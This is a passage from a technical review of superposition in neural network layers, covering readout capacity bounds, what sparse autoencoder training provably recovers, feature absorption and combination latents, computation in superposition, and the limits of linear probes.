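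The definition of success matters much more. Under the theorem, an input fails if even one of the million readings is off by ε. If a million features have random directions in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of them are active with value 1, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.16. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 690 inactive features would pass by accident, and most detections would be false. With a cut-off of 0.7, the normal approximation predicts about 4 false detections and about 3 missed features. A fixed linear readout would therefore find about 97 of the 100 active features on a typical input, even though no choice of directions and weights could pass the worst-case test at this width.

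As in the two-feature example, a linear readout does much worse when measured by explained variance. Shi and colleagues show that for independent features of equal variance, any linear readout leaves at least a fraction 1 − d/m of the total variance unexplained, which is 99.6% in this example. The interference has a variance of about 0.024. This is small next to an active value of 1, but much larger than each feature's own variance, which is only 0.0001 because the feature is rarely active. A regression probe could therefore explain almost none of the variance of a feature that a classifier detects almost perfectly.

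### Random inputs to a given dictionary

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dictionary fixed and makes only the inputs random. Each of m binary features is active independently with probability p, so k = pm features are active on average. The decoder reads each feature along its own direction, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. It succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. The offset subtracts the average interference and a further one half, so the remaining error must stay below one half.

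Their result is simplest for a tight frame, a set of directions spread so evenly that the sum of (aᵢ · v)² over all the directions is the same for every vector v of length 1. With directions of length 1, the interference then has a variance of at most k/d. Bernstein's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms using its variance and the size of its largest possible term, which here is at most the largest overlap μ. The decoder succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

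k ≤ d (1/(8 log(2m/δ)) − μ/6)

When μ is much smaller than 1/log m, the last term is negligible, and the condition becomes Vompa's formula with ε = 0.5. The decoder can then handle up to about d/log m active features. To also recover values to within an error ε below 1, Ivanitskiy and colleagues double the output, because an active feature passes the ReLU at about one half. Doubling the output also doubles the error, so the leading term falls to ε²/(8 log(2m/δ)).

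The overlap term is a serious restriction at realistic widths. With a million features and δ = 0.01, the bound is positive only if μ is below about 0.039. At a width of 4,096, a tight frame that reached the Welch minimum of 0.0156 could have 16 active features. But among a million random directions of that width, some pair overlaps by about 0.11, and the bound guarantees nothing for a tight frame with such a pair. Although one overlap of 0.11 does little harm by itself, Bernstein's inequality treats every term as if it could be as large as the largest overlap.

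Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact worst-case test for this decoder. An inactive feature's reading is highest when the active features are the k with the largest positive overlaps with it. An active feature's reading is lowest when the other k − 1 active features are those with the most negative overlaps with it. For directions of length 1, a suitable offset exists exactly when, for every feature, the absolute values of these 2k − 1 overlaps sum to less than 1. This is easy to check for a particular dictionary, unlike the corresponding condition for sparse optimisation.

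For vectors with independent normal coordinates, they prove that the largest k lies between orders √(d/log m) and √d with probability at least 90%. They also find the largest k exactly for equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap μ, equal to the Welch minimum. If such a frame has more than d + 1 directions, the largest k is ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋, which is about √d/2 when m is much larger than d.

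One example in the paper has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with overlaps of 1/7 or −1/7. The decoder can recover any 3 active features, but it fails on some sets of 4, because an inactive feature with 4 positive overlaps scores 4/7, the same as an active feature with 3 negative overlaps. It can still recover a set of 6 shown in a figure, with a cut-off of 6/7.

The d/log m scaling allows more active features than the √d scaling only in wide layers. With a million features and a width of 4,096, the leading term of the random-input bound gives 27 active features, while √d/2 is 32. At a width of 65,536, the figures are about 430 and 128. Equiangular frames also hold at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, so they cannot provide exponentially many features.

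### Learned directions are not quite random

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared learned directions with random ones. They used each feature's leverage hᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily a linear readout can separate the feature from the rest. If the readout gives feature i its full value, its interference, the sum of its squared responses to all the other features, must be at least 1/hᵢ − 1. The leverages of m features in d dimensions always sum to d, so the average interference is lowest when they all equal d/m. Random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum.

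All 40 learned matrices measured, 24 SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from another model, had more interference than random matrices of the same shape. Their interference was between 0.55% and 20% above the minimum. For SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model, interference was within 0.65% of the minimum, which suggests that most of the excess reflects what the model had learned.

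If the excess were spread evenly over all features, 20% more interference variance would require only about 20% more dimensions. But Borobia and colleagues found uneven leverages, so some features have more interference than average. In the worst case, the number of active features at which no linear readout can recover some feature was 4 to 40 lower than for random directions. The columns of an SAE decoder may also differ from the model's real feature directions, and dead latents affect the measurement.

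Correlations between features are a greater worry, because the matrices alone do not show which features are active together. Training adapts a network's directions to its inputs, so the independence assumed in Vompa's theorem may not hold. If related features have similar directions and tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" did in the Wikipedia experiment, their interference may mostly have the same sign. Shi and colleagues point out that correlations can help or hurt. Features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference. Features that often occur together may need more separation, or may help to reconstruct each other.

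### A fixed number or a fixed share of active features

Some papers on superposition conclude that a layer can store exponentially many features, while others conclude that it can store a limited number per dimension. Both can be true, because the answer depends on how k changes as m grows.

If the number of active features k stays fixed, the number of features, m = (δ/2) e^(dε²/2k), grows exponentially with the dimension d. With 20 active features and ε = 0.5, every 111 extra dimensions double m.

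If instead each feature is active with a fixed probability p, then adding features also adds interference. Putting k = pm into the condition for typical inputs gives

m log(2m/δ) ≤ dε²/(2p)

The logarithm changes slowly, so m grows almost in proportion to d.

Linear readout of every combination scales worse. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires an ε that grows with m when k = pm. The earlier calculation with squared entries does cover it. For ε = 0.5 it gives

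m ≤ d (2 + 1/(p²m))

When m is far below 1/p², this limits m to about √d/p, so four times as many dimensions allow only about twice as many features. In extremely wide layers, the limit approaches 2d, which is only twice the number of features that perpendicular directions provide without superposition.

The table compares these cases for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, with exactly pm features active in the two columns on the right. The theorem guarantees the typical-input figures, while the last column gives an upper bound.

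| Dimensions | Typical inputs, k = 20 | Typical inputs, p = 1/10,000 | Every combination, p = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 660 million | 287,000 | at most 644,000 |
| 16,384 | over 10⁴² | 1.07 million | at most 1.30 million |
| 65,536 | over 10¹⁷⁵ | 4.0 million | at most 2.6 million |

Only at 65,536 dimensions does the guarantee for typical inputs exceed the worst-case ceiling, which proves that typical inputs are easier at that width.

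A better decoder does not restore exponential growth when p is fixed. Sparse optimisation needs a dimension of order k log(m/k), which is proportional to m because k = pm. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a limit for any decoder when the feature values have a well-behaved continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution. The total squared value of the features is of order pm, but only order d of this can be recovered, so at most a constant times d/p features can be recovered well. The limit holds even if the decoder knows which features are active, because d numbers cannot determine many more than d independent values.

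That proof does not apply to binary features, but limited precision has a similar effect. Shi and colleagues bound the number of distinct messages an activation can carry when each coordinate has finitely many distinguishable levels. With 256 levels, a coordinate carries at most 8 bits. If p is 1/10,000, specifying a typical input takes about 0.0015 bits per feature, so no decoder could recover more than about 5,400 features per dimension. The table's guarantee for linear readout at a width of 4,096 is about 70 features per dimension.

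Neither assumption fits language exactly. Garg and colleagues justify sparsity by saying both that a small number of features are active and that a text expresses a small fraction of possible concepts. They prefer a k of order log m, which lies between the two cases. A k of this size would arise if features varied widely in frequency, for example if the most common feature were active on half of all inputs, the second on a quarter, the third on a sixth, and so on. On average, about 7 of a million features would then be active, or about 11 of a billion. The number of features a layer could hold would grow roughly like e^(ε√d), faster than any power of d but slower than the exponential for fixed k.

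A fixed p would mean that newly added features are as common as the old ones. This seems unlikely for very specific properties, such as mentions of one person, but more plausible for finer distinctions in grammar, which could apply to a large share of tokens. Deciding between these cases for a real model would require knowing how often its features are active, including those no SAE has found. The L0 of an SAE does not measure this, because it depends on the researcher's settings.

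## What training a sparse autoencoder provably recovers

The bounds so far assume that the decoder is given the direction of every feature. SAE training starts from activations alone, so it has to learn a dictionary whose columns match the feature directions and also find the code for each activation, meaning the list of feature values that produced it. Solving one of these problems does not guarantee solving the other.

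### Codes and dictionaries

Even a perfect dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. Suppose four features have directions in a plane, with a₁ and a₂ at right angles, a₃ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and a₄ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2. Then

2a₁ + a₂ = (3a₃ + a₄)/√2

so the same activation has two codes, each with two active features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder that makes use of all the directions has a rival that reconstructs just as well but activates different latents on some inputs.

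The restricted isometry property rules this out, but it has to hold for every set of 2k features. That is impractical to check, and most of those sets never occur in text. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for sets that combine the active features of two inputs that occur.

Learning the dictionary also requires varied data. Activations in which only features 1 and 2 are active fill part of a plane if the two values vary enough. This plane contains a₁ and a₂, but many other pairs of directions span the same plane, so it is not enough to identify a₁. Activations in which only features 1 and 3 are active fill part of a second plane, which meets the first along a single line, the direction a₁. If feature 1 never occurred without feature 2, there would be no second plane to identify a₁ in this way.

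Nelson and colleagues assume that the values vary freely within each set of active features, and that for every feature there are pairs of inputs that have only that feature in common. Two SAEs that meet all the conditions and reconstruct almost every activation closely must then have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. The difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. If the true features meet the same conditions, they count as one of the two solutions, so the SAE must match them.

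That conclusion requires the SAE to have the right width and L0, and researchers know neither for a language model. The theorem also compares finished solutions and does not show that training reaches one. In practice, two SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features.

### Why one pass cannot be exact

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every code exactly, even when training has found the true dictionary and sparse optimisation could recover every code. Their theorem applies whenever there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together.

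The proof is short when feature values vary continuously. Let Mᵢⱼ again be the response of latent i to feature j, and cᵢ the latent's offset. When only features i and j are active, latent i must give

Mᵢᵢfᵢ + Mᵢⱼfⱼ + cᵢ = fᵢ

for all positive values of fᵢ and fⱼ. This is only possible if Mᵢᵢ = 1, Mᵢⱼ = 0 and cᵢ = 0. Since any pair of features may occur, M has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank is m. But M has rank at most d, as in the lower bound for linear readout, so no such encoder exists. O'Neill and colleagues give the argument for ReLU encoders. In this form it also covers TopK and JumpReLU, because a latent that stays on passes its weighted sum through unchanged.

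The theorem does not limit how small the error can be. The bounds of Garg and colleagues and of Vompa allow an error of ε, so they are more informative about its size. O'Neill and colleagues point out that their theorem does not conflict with earlier proofs that autoencoders can succeed at recovery, because those proofs assume randomly drawn codes, assume training starts near the true dictionary, or allow approximate answers.

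Recovering exact values is also a stricter goal than finding which features are active. Makhzani and Frey proved in 2013 that one encoder pass identifies the active features if the dictionary's directions overlap little enough. A least-squares fit to the active features' directions then gives their exact values, provided those directions are linearly independent. An encoder with this second step is no longer single-pass, so the theorem does not apply to it.

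### Shrinking and vanishing features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) examines what the best possible SAE would recover and concludes that SAEs generally fail unless the true features are extremely sparse.

Their SAE has no offsets and no sparsity penalty, and it uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. The features are independent, and each is active with probability p. Theorem 1 covers features that fall into separate groups, such as two opposite directions on a line or three directions at 120° in a plane. According to the theorem, an optimal dictionary consists of the true directions, with any spare latents set to zero. Each latent then has the value

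zᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ · x)

In these arrangements no two directions have a positive overlap, so interference can only lower a latent's value. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking when the latent loses part of its value and feature vanishing when it loses all of it.

Their first example has three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Feature values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature had the largest value, but its latent is smaller than the first feature's. The SAE still reconstructs the activation exactly. As in the two-feature example at the start, the encoder cannot distinguish the original values from the ones it outputs, because both produce the same activation.

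The second example uses three directions at 120°, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features vanish, each for a different reason. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the activation unchanged. Sparse optimisation would therefore return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which loses the third feature but reconstructs the activation exactly and keeps the two strongest features in the right order. The further drop to 0.3, 0 and 0 is an amortisation gap, which loses the second feature and makes the reconstruction inexact.

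In both examples, the dictionary is correct and only the codes are wrong. All three features are also active at once in a two-dimensional space, so the activity is about as dense as it can be.

Theorem 1 does not hold in general. In the second example, suppose the SAE has four latents, pointing up, down, left and right. A positive coordinate activates one latent and a negative coordinate activates the opposite one, so this SAE reconstructs every point of the plane exactly. The three true directions with a spare latent at zero do worse, because they leave an error whenever two features are active together. The proof shows that the average error vector is zero, which is not enough to minimise the squared error. In any d-dimensional layer, 2d latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct every activation exactly without matching any features.

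### The extreme-sparsity condition

Theorems 2 and 3 concern the limit as p goes to zero, where nearly every nonzero activation contains just one feature. If no two directions have a positive overlap, that feature's latent gives its exact value and all other latents stay at zero, so the true dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly.

For 99% of the inputs with any active feature to have only one, the average number of active features per input has to be about 0.02. The condition on overlaps is also strict, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive overlap between any two. A layer of 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 8,192 such features. In Cui and colleagues' synthetic experiments, latents responded to fewer features as sparsity increased, but those experiments had 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could have satisfied the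 overlap condition.

Theorem 3's further claim, that the true dictionary is the only optimum when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, also has a counterexample. If four features lie along the positive and negative axes of a plane and all four latents are rotated 45° from them, a feature with value 1 activates two latents at 0.71 each, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

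An L1 penalty would fix this, because the two latents add up to 1.41, while a single correct latent has a value of only 1. In general, when latents reconstruct an activation exactly, their sum is at least the activation's length, and equals it only if every active latent points in the activation's direction. So when one feature is active at a time, a sparsity penalty favours the true directions, however they overlap. Cui and colleagues left the penalty out because some SAEs, such as TopK, do not have one, but TopK enforces sparsity in another way.

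### The reweighted remedy

Cui and colleagues trace the failures to the loss, which measures errors in the activation when the goal is to recover the feature values. If the value of feature i is wrong by gᵢ, the two errors are

‖g₁a₁ + … + gₘaₘ‖² and g₁² + … + gₘ²

The activation error can be small while the squared errors in the values are large, because errors along opposite directions cancel. In the first example, the second and third values are both too low by 0.8, so the squared errors in the values add up to 1.28 even though the activation error is zero.

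Cui and colleagues propose multiplying the error in each coordinate of the activation by a weight. Coordinates that mix many features get small weights, so interference there counts less. This assumes that some coordinates carry fewer features than others, and that a measurable quantity indicates which ones. They use the variance for this. But in a language model, feature directions need not line up with the coordinates.

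The supporting theorem gives the difference between the two errors when the encoder already has the true directions. It does not show that training with the new loss leads to better codes. The weights cannot fix the first example, where the activation error is zero under any weighting. They also cannot make the two errors match in general when m is larger than d, because some combinations of value errors always cancel completely in the activation.

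On synthetic data, the weighted SAE recovered feature values more accurately when features were dense. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised the average auto-interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points. That score measures how well a language model can predict which inputs activate a latent from a short description of it. A higher score means the latents are easier to describe, but they may still not be the model's own features.

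*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, separates the two problems more explicitly. It shows that the codes can be wrong even when reconstruction is exact and the dictionary is correct. Its upper bound on the error in the codes depends on sparsity and on the overlaps in the dictionary. Its lower bound comes from instability when the SAE decodes its latents and encodes the result. As a remedy, the paper proposes a training penalty that encourages self-consistent latents.

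The reasoning behind such a penalty is that an encoder able to recover every code would return any valid code unchanged after decoding and re-encoding. But a code can pass this test and still lack features. In the second example of Cui and colleagues, the latents 0.3, 0 and 0 decode to (0, 0.3), which encodes to 0.3, 0 and 0 again, although two features are missing.

### A guarantee for training

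*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular training method finds every feature direction. The paper first shows that the data determine the directions. As a rough illustration, the average of all activations in which a "dog" feature is active points mainly along that feature's direction, because the other active features differ from input to input. This works only if no other feature is active alongside "dog" too often.

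Their theorem on training makes the following assumptions:

- The number of active features stays constant as m grows, and m grows no faster than a power of d.
- No feature shares more than a small fraction of its inputs, well below 1/√m, with any one other feature.
- All features occur about equally often and are reasonably strong when they do.
- The directions are random, with independent normal coordinates.

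The method fixes a negative offset for all latents, which keeps each one inactive on most inputs. It also makes the SAE's output so small that the latents do not affect one another during training. If the SAE is wide enough, at least one latent per feature will by chance start unusually well aligned with that feature. This latent responds mostly to inputs that contain the feature, so each update turns its weights further towards the feature's direction. After a constant number of steps, the cosine similarity between the weights and that direction is close to 1.

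If k active features share the activation equally, Chen and colleagues' proof requires about m/qᵏ latents, where m is the number of features and q is the fraction of inputs on which a latent is active. With a million features and k = 3, their other conditions put q below about 1/10,000, so the proof requires at least 10¹⁸ latents. In their experiments, about three latents per feature were enough. Once one latent had learned a feature, its contribution to the reconstruction made others less likely to learn the same one. The proof does not cover this benefit of interaction between latents.

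The limit on co-occurrence is harder to dismiss. For a million features, 1/√m is 0.1%. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, is also active on 1% of the tokens where any other feature is active, so it exceeds the limit. In simulations, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m, which suggests that the limit is not just an artifact of the proof.

The two papers reach opposite conclusions largely because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues require that, for each feature, some latent points along its direction. The solution in Theorem 1 of Cui and colleagues would pass that test, because its dictionary consists of the true directions. It fails only when judged by its codes, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee about codes. Their theorem also does not identify which latents match features, and with 10¹⁸ latents and a million features,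 almost all of the latents could match none.

Neither result covers features that regularly occur together. Cui and colleagues assume independence, and Chen and colleagues require co-occurrence to be rare.

### Latents for combinations of features

When features occur together, the sparsity penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes an SAE with three latents and three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE could learn one latent for each feature, or it could leave out feature 3 and learn latents for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone, and the combination of both.

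To compare the two, suppose the three directions are perpendicular and every active feature has the value 1. Features 1 and 2 are both active on a fraction P of inputs, and feature 3 is active on a fraction Q. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents, without offsets, and the encoder finds the code that minimizes this loss for each input. For a component of size v along a latent's direction, the best value of the latent is v − λ/2, so the component adds λv − λ²/4 to the loss.

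With separate latents, an input containing features 1 and 2 costs 2λ − λ²/2. The combined latent points along (a₁ + a₂)/√2, and the component in that direction is √2, so the cost falls to √2λ − λ²/4. Leaving out feature 3 raises the cost of each input that contains it by (1 − λ/2)². The dictionary with the combination therefore has the lower loss if

P((2 − √2)λ − λ²/4) > Q(1 − λ/2)²

For λ = 0.1, this happens when the pair is more than about 16 times as common as feature 3. For λ = 0.5, about 2.4 times as common is enough. A stronger sparsity penalty therefore makes a rare feature more likely to go missing.

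With a fourth latent, the SAE no longer has to give up feature 3. But its loss is still lower if the extra latent represents features 1 and 2 together than if it goes unused, however rarely the two occur together. Till adds that if they occur together in varying proportions, the SAE may use more latents for the different mixtures.

A one-pass encoder can produce these codes when features are either 0 or 1. The latent for the pair can be √2 · ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), and the latent for feature 1 alone can be ReLU(f₁ − f₂). The first uses the same calculation that derives "is a question in French" from "is a question" and "is in French". An SAE can therefore have a clear, interpretable latent for a combination of features that the model does not store along a separate direction.

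The problem is worse when one feature implies another. Suppose every input that activates the feature "dog" also activates "animal". The SAE then does not need a latent for the "dog" direction by itself. It can use one latent for "animal" and another for the sum of the two directions. This takes no extra latents, reconstructs just as well and activates one latent for a dog instead of the true dictionary's two. The "animal" latent then does not activate on dogs, which researchers call feature absorption. *Broken Latents* describes such a latent as tracking the parent feature with exceptions.

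Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming how the data arise. The paper derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty, one of which is that no latent is active only when another is. The penalty therefore forces a hierarchy such as "animal" and "dog" to split, even if the model stores the two features separately. Independent features satisfy the conditions, and so do strongly correlated ones if each can take its full range of values while the other is off.

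Blended latents can also arise without a sparsity penalty. *Feature Hedging* (2025) analyses an SAE with a single latent for a parent feature and its child. The best latent mixed both directions, because reconstructing two features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. Adding an L1 penalty did not change this. Widening the SAE reduces this kind of blending, but it also adds latents that can come to represent combinations of features under the sparsity penalty.

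Till proposed a further penalty on decoder directions that are not perpendicular, because the direction for a combination of features overlaps with the directions for those features. When a reader tried it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. But features in superposition must also overlap, so a strong penalty could push the dictionary away from their true directions.

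Combination latents seem to be common in practice. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives "red triangle" as an example of what an SAE might learn in place of "red" and "triangle". According to the same paper, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first and found that many of the first SAE's latents are approximately sparse mixtures of a smaller set of more basic ones.

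## Storing a feature, computing it, and reading it with a probe

An SAE latent for "red triangle" may match a direction that the model writes, or it may only combine the stored features "red" and "triangle". A linear probe that detects "red triangle" doesn't show which is true either. A layer can compute more new features than it has neurons, and a probe can also detect features that no layer has computed.

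### How much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit arrive at their limit, of order d²/log d outputs for a layer of d neurons, by counting tasks. Take m′ different pairs of binary input features. The task is to output the AND of every pair in a specified order. There are m′! possible orders and therefore m′! tasks, and a single architecture has to perform any of them when given suitable parameters. Different tasks need different parameters, and B bits have only 2^B possible values, so

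B ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂(m′/e)

where e is about 2.718. Copying m′ inputs to the output in a specified order gives the same count.

To express this limit in terms of the width d, Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of layers, each with a d × d matrix of weights, and a fixed number of bits per weight. B is then of order d², so m′ is at most of order d²/log d. With 8-bit weights, for example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 134 million bits, enough to compute at most 6.3 million outputs. Far more features can be stored at this width, since Vompa's formula for typical inputs guarantees a linear readout of more than 10¹⁰⁸ features when two are active at a time.

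Allowing mistakes does not change the limit much. Adler and Shavit test each task on m′ inputs, one for each pair, in which only that pair is active. If they tested on every input with two active features, a network that always output 0 might be right nearly every time. If the network may fail on a fraction δ of the test inputs, they count only tasks that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2δ of them, so that an imperfect network is still closer to its own task than to any other. At least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! such tasks exist, so an error rate of 10% lowers the required number of bits by only about a fifth.

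The fixed order may seem artificial, since a later layer could use the outputs in any order. Without a fixed order, a task is just a set of pairs, and the requirement falls to order m′ bits, as long as the task uses at most half of all possible pairs. This removes the logarithm, but the number of outputs is still limited to order d².

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family. A particular trained network computes one function, which may need far fewer parameters. Adler and Shavit suggest, but do not prove, that a similar bound might hold for language models, because training one architecture on differently shuffled copies of a corpus would probably produce different functions.

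### Many ANDs in few neurons

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the lower bound, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons when the bound is of order √(m′ log m′). In the simplest case, each output has a small random set of neurons. Each of the output's two input features adds 1 to every neuron in the set. Each neuron then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both features are. The average over the set gives the value of the AND. Sets for different outputs overlap, which adds noise, but the noise is small enough for a threshold to remove.

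No layer has to hold the m inputs separately. Adler and Shavit multiply the matrix that unpacks the stored features by the matrix that sends them to their neurons, which leaves a single d × d matrix. Features that appear in many pairs would switch on too many neurons, so the construction handles them differently. It assumes that at most two inputs are active. For k active inputs, the width grows by a factor of order k·2ᵏ log m, and k·2ᵏ is about 21 million when k is 20.

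Hänni and colleagues compute the ANDs of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs with even fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so its ReLU is on whenever at least two of those inputs are active. The readout for a pair averages the neurons that receive both of its features. The number of neurons grows like a power of log m if every input has its own coordinate, and like √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the inputs are in superposition.

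This does not contradict the lower bound, because the counting argument needs a large family of tasks and computing all pairs is a single fixed task. The readouts also contain information about which output is which, and the neuron count does not include it. The network can still be large in practice despite the slow growth. Shi and colleagues point out that one factor in the formula, the eighth power of log₂ m, is about 25 billion for a million features.

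A probe could find the AND of two features even in an untrained layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, all pairwise ANDs are linearly accessible in its output, with an error that shrinks roughly like 1/√d. The readout for a pair adds the activations of the neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracts the rest.

### The dispute over compressed computation

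It is harder to tell whether training leads to such solutions. As Shi and colleagues recount, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another reason for the lower loss. The network had a residual connection around its neurons and a fixed random embedding, which together made the task equivalent to

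y = ReLU(f) + Af

where f is the list of inputs and A is a matrix that mixes them. Without the mixing term, the advantage over the simple network disappeared. With it, the neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 leading directions of A. This evidence comes from single training runs. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built from the mixing matrix alone showed a similar pattern of losses but did not fully match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

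Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term and changed the loss. The network again handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest when trained on squared errors, but it approximately computed all 100 ReLUs when trained on the fourth power of the errors. Each input then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the second input's output became the largest in every pair they tested. The outputs were somewhat too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1.

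The loss matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Ten errors of 0.3 have squares that add up to 0.9, nearly as much as a single error of 1, but their fourth powers add up to only 0.08. These experiments show that a small network can learn to compute in superposition, but language models train on a different task with a different loss.

### Reading combinations that no layer has computed

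Suppose an activation stores two independent binary features, a and b, and nothing else in it depends on them. A linear probe that can read both can also read a + b, which is 2 when both are active and at most 1 otherwise. The rule a + b > 1.5 therefore classifies "a and b" perfectly, even though the model hasn't computed "a and b". With a thousand stored features, probes could classify the AND of each of the 499,500 pairs in this way. Similar rules work for "a or b" and for "a but not b".

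No linear rule can compute "exactly one of a and b", known as their XOR. For any linear score of a and b, the scores for "a only" and "b only" add up to the same total as the scores for "neither" and "both". If the first two are each above a threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well. Every linear rule therefore gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. If a and b are independent fair coins, each combination makes up a quarter of the inputs, so no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy. The rule for "a or b" reaches 75% because it is wrong only when both are active.

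A linear rule can classify the XOR of a and b more accurately when the two features are rarer. If a and b are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only 0.01% of them, so the rule for "a or b" classifies the XOR with 99.99% accuracy. High probe accuracy on a rare property is therefore weak evidence that the network stores it, even if no linear rule computes the property exactly.

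Interference limits how many ANDs a probe can read. If the reading of each stored feature is off by less than 0.25, the sum of two readings is off by less than 0.5, and the probe gets every AND right. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how many dimensions typical inputs require when the feature directions are random and k is large.

With typical interference of about √(k/d), the highest and lowest readings among the k active features differ from 1 by about

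s = √(k/d) · √(2 log k)

The highest reading among the inactive features is about √(k/d) · √(2 log m), which equals 2s when m = k⁴. Recognising every feature requires the lowest active reading to exceed the highest inactive one, so 1 − s > 2s. This means d > 18k log k. Recognising every AND requires the lowest sum of two active readings, 2 − 2s, to exceed the highest sum of an active and an inactive reading, 1 + 3s. This means d > 50k log k. For 100 active features out of 100 million, these formulas give about 8,300 dimensions for the features and 23,000 for their ANDs. A decoder that identifies the active features before combining them needs only the smaller number of dimensions.

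A probe that estimates values does worse on ANDs than one that classifies. The sum a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2, while the AND is 0, 0 and 1. If each feature is active with probability p, the best linear estimate explains a share of the AND's variance equal to

2p/(1 + p)

This is two thirds for fair coins but only 2% for p = 0.01. However, a poor regression fit doesn't show that a feature is computable, because interference can also cause a poor fit for stored features, as it did in the earlier example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

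### How many labels a probe can memorise

With few examples, a linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. It has d + 1 adjustable numbers, which are its d weights and a threshold. If there are d + 1 examples and they do not all lie in a space of fewer than d dimensions, these numbers can be set to give each example any desired score, so the probe can fit every possible labelling.

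Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 extends the count to larger sets. If N points are in general position, so that no d + 1 of them lie in a common hyperplane, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit is

2 Σ C(N − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to d

where C(N − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N − 1. When N is at most d + 1, this equals 2ᴺ, which is all of them. When N is 2(d + 1), it is exactly half of them. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit any labels on 4,097 examples, and it has an even chance of fitting random labels on 8,194.

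Researchers therefore test probes on examples left out of training. This shows whether a probe has memorised its labels, but not whether it computes the feature itself instead of reading a stored one, since the rule a + b > 1.5 works just as well on new inputs.

### Why a failed probe does not show absence

Failure is ambiguous too. An activation that stores a and b fully determines their XOR, and a small ReLU network could compute it as

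ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

Yet a linear probe is at most 75% accurate when a and b are fair coins. The features themselves may also be hard to read with a linear probe. For the two rare features that shared one dimension, only the ReLU decoder could estimate the values well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure from language models more accurately than comparable linear probes did in several languages.

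Switching to a nonlinear probe does not always help. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated one of its analyses using a probe with a hidden layer, on models where a linear probe had done poorly, and the new probe recovered nothing more. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be, and reports results for both linear and nonlinear probes.

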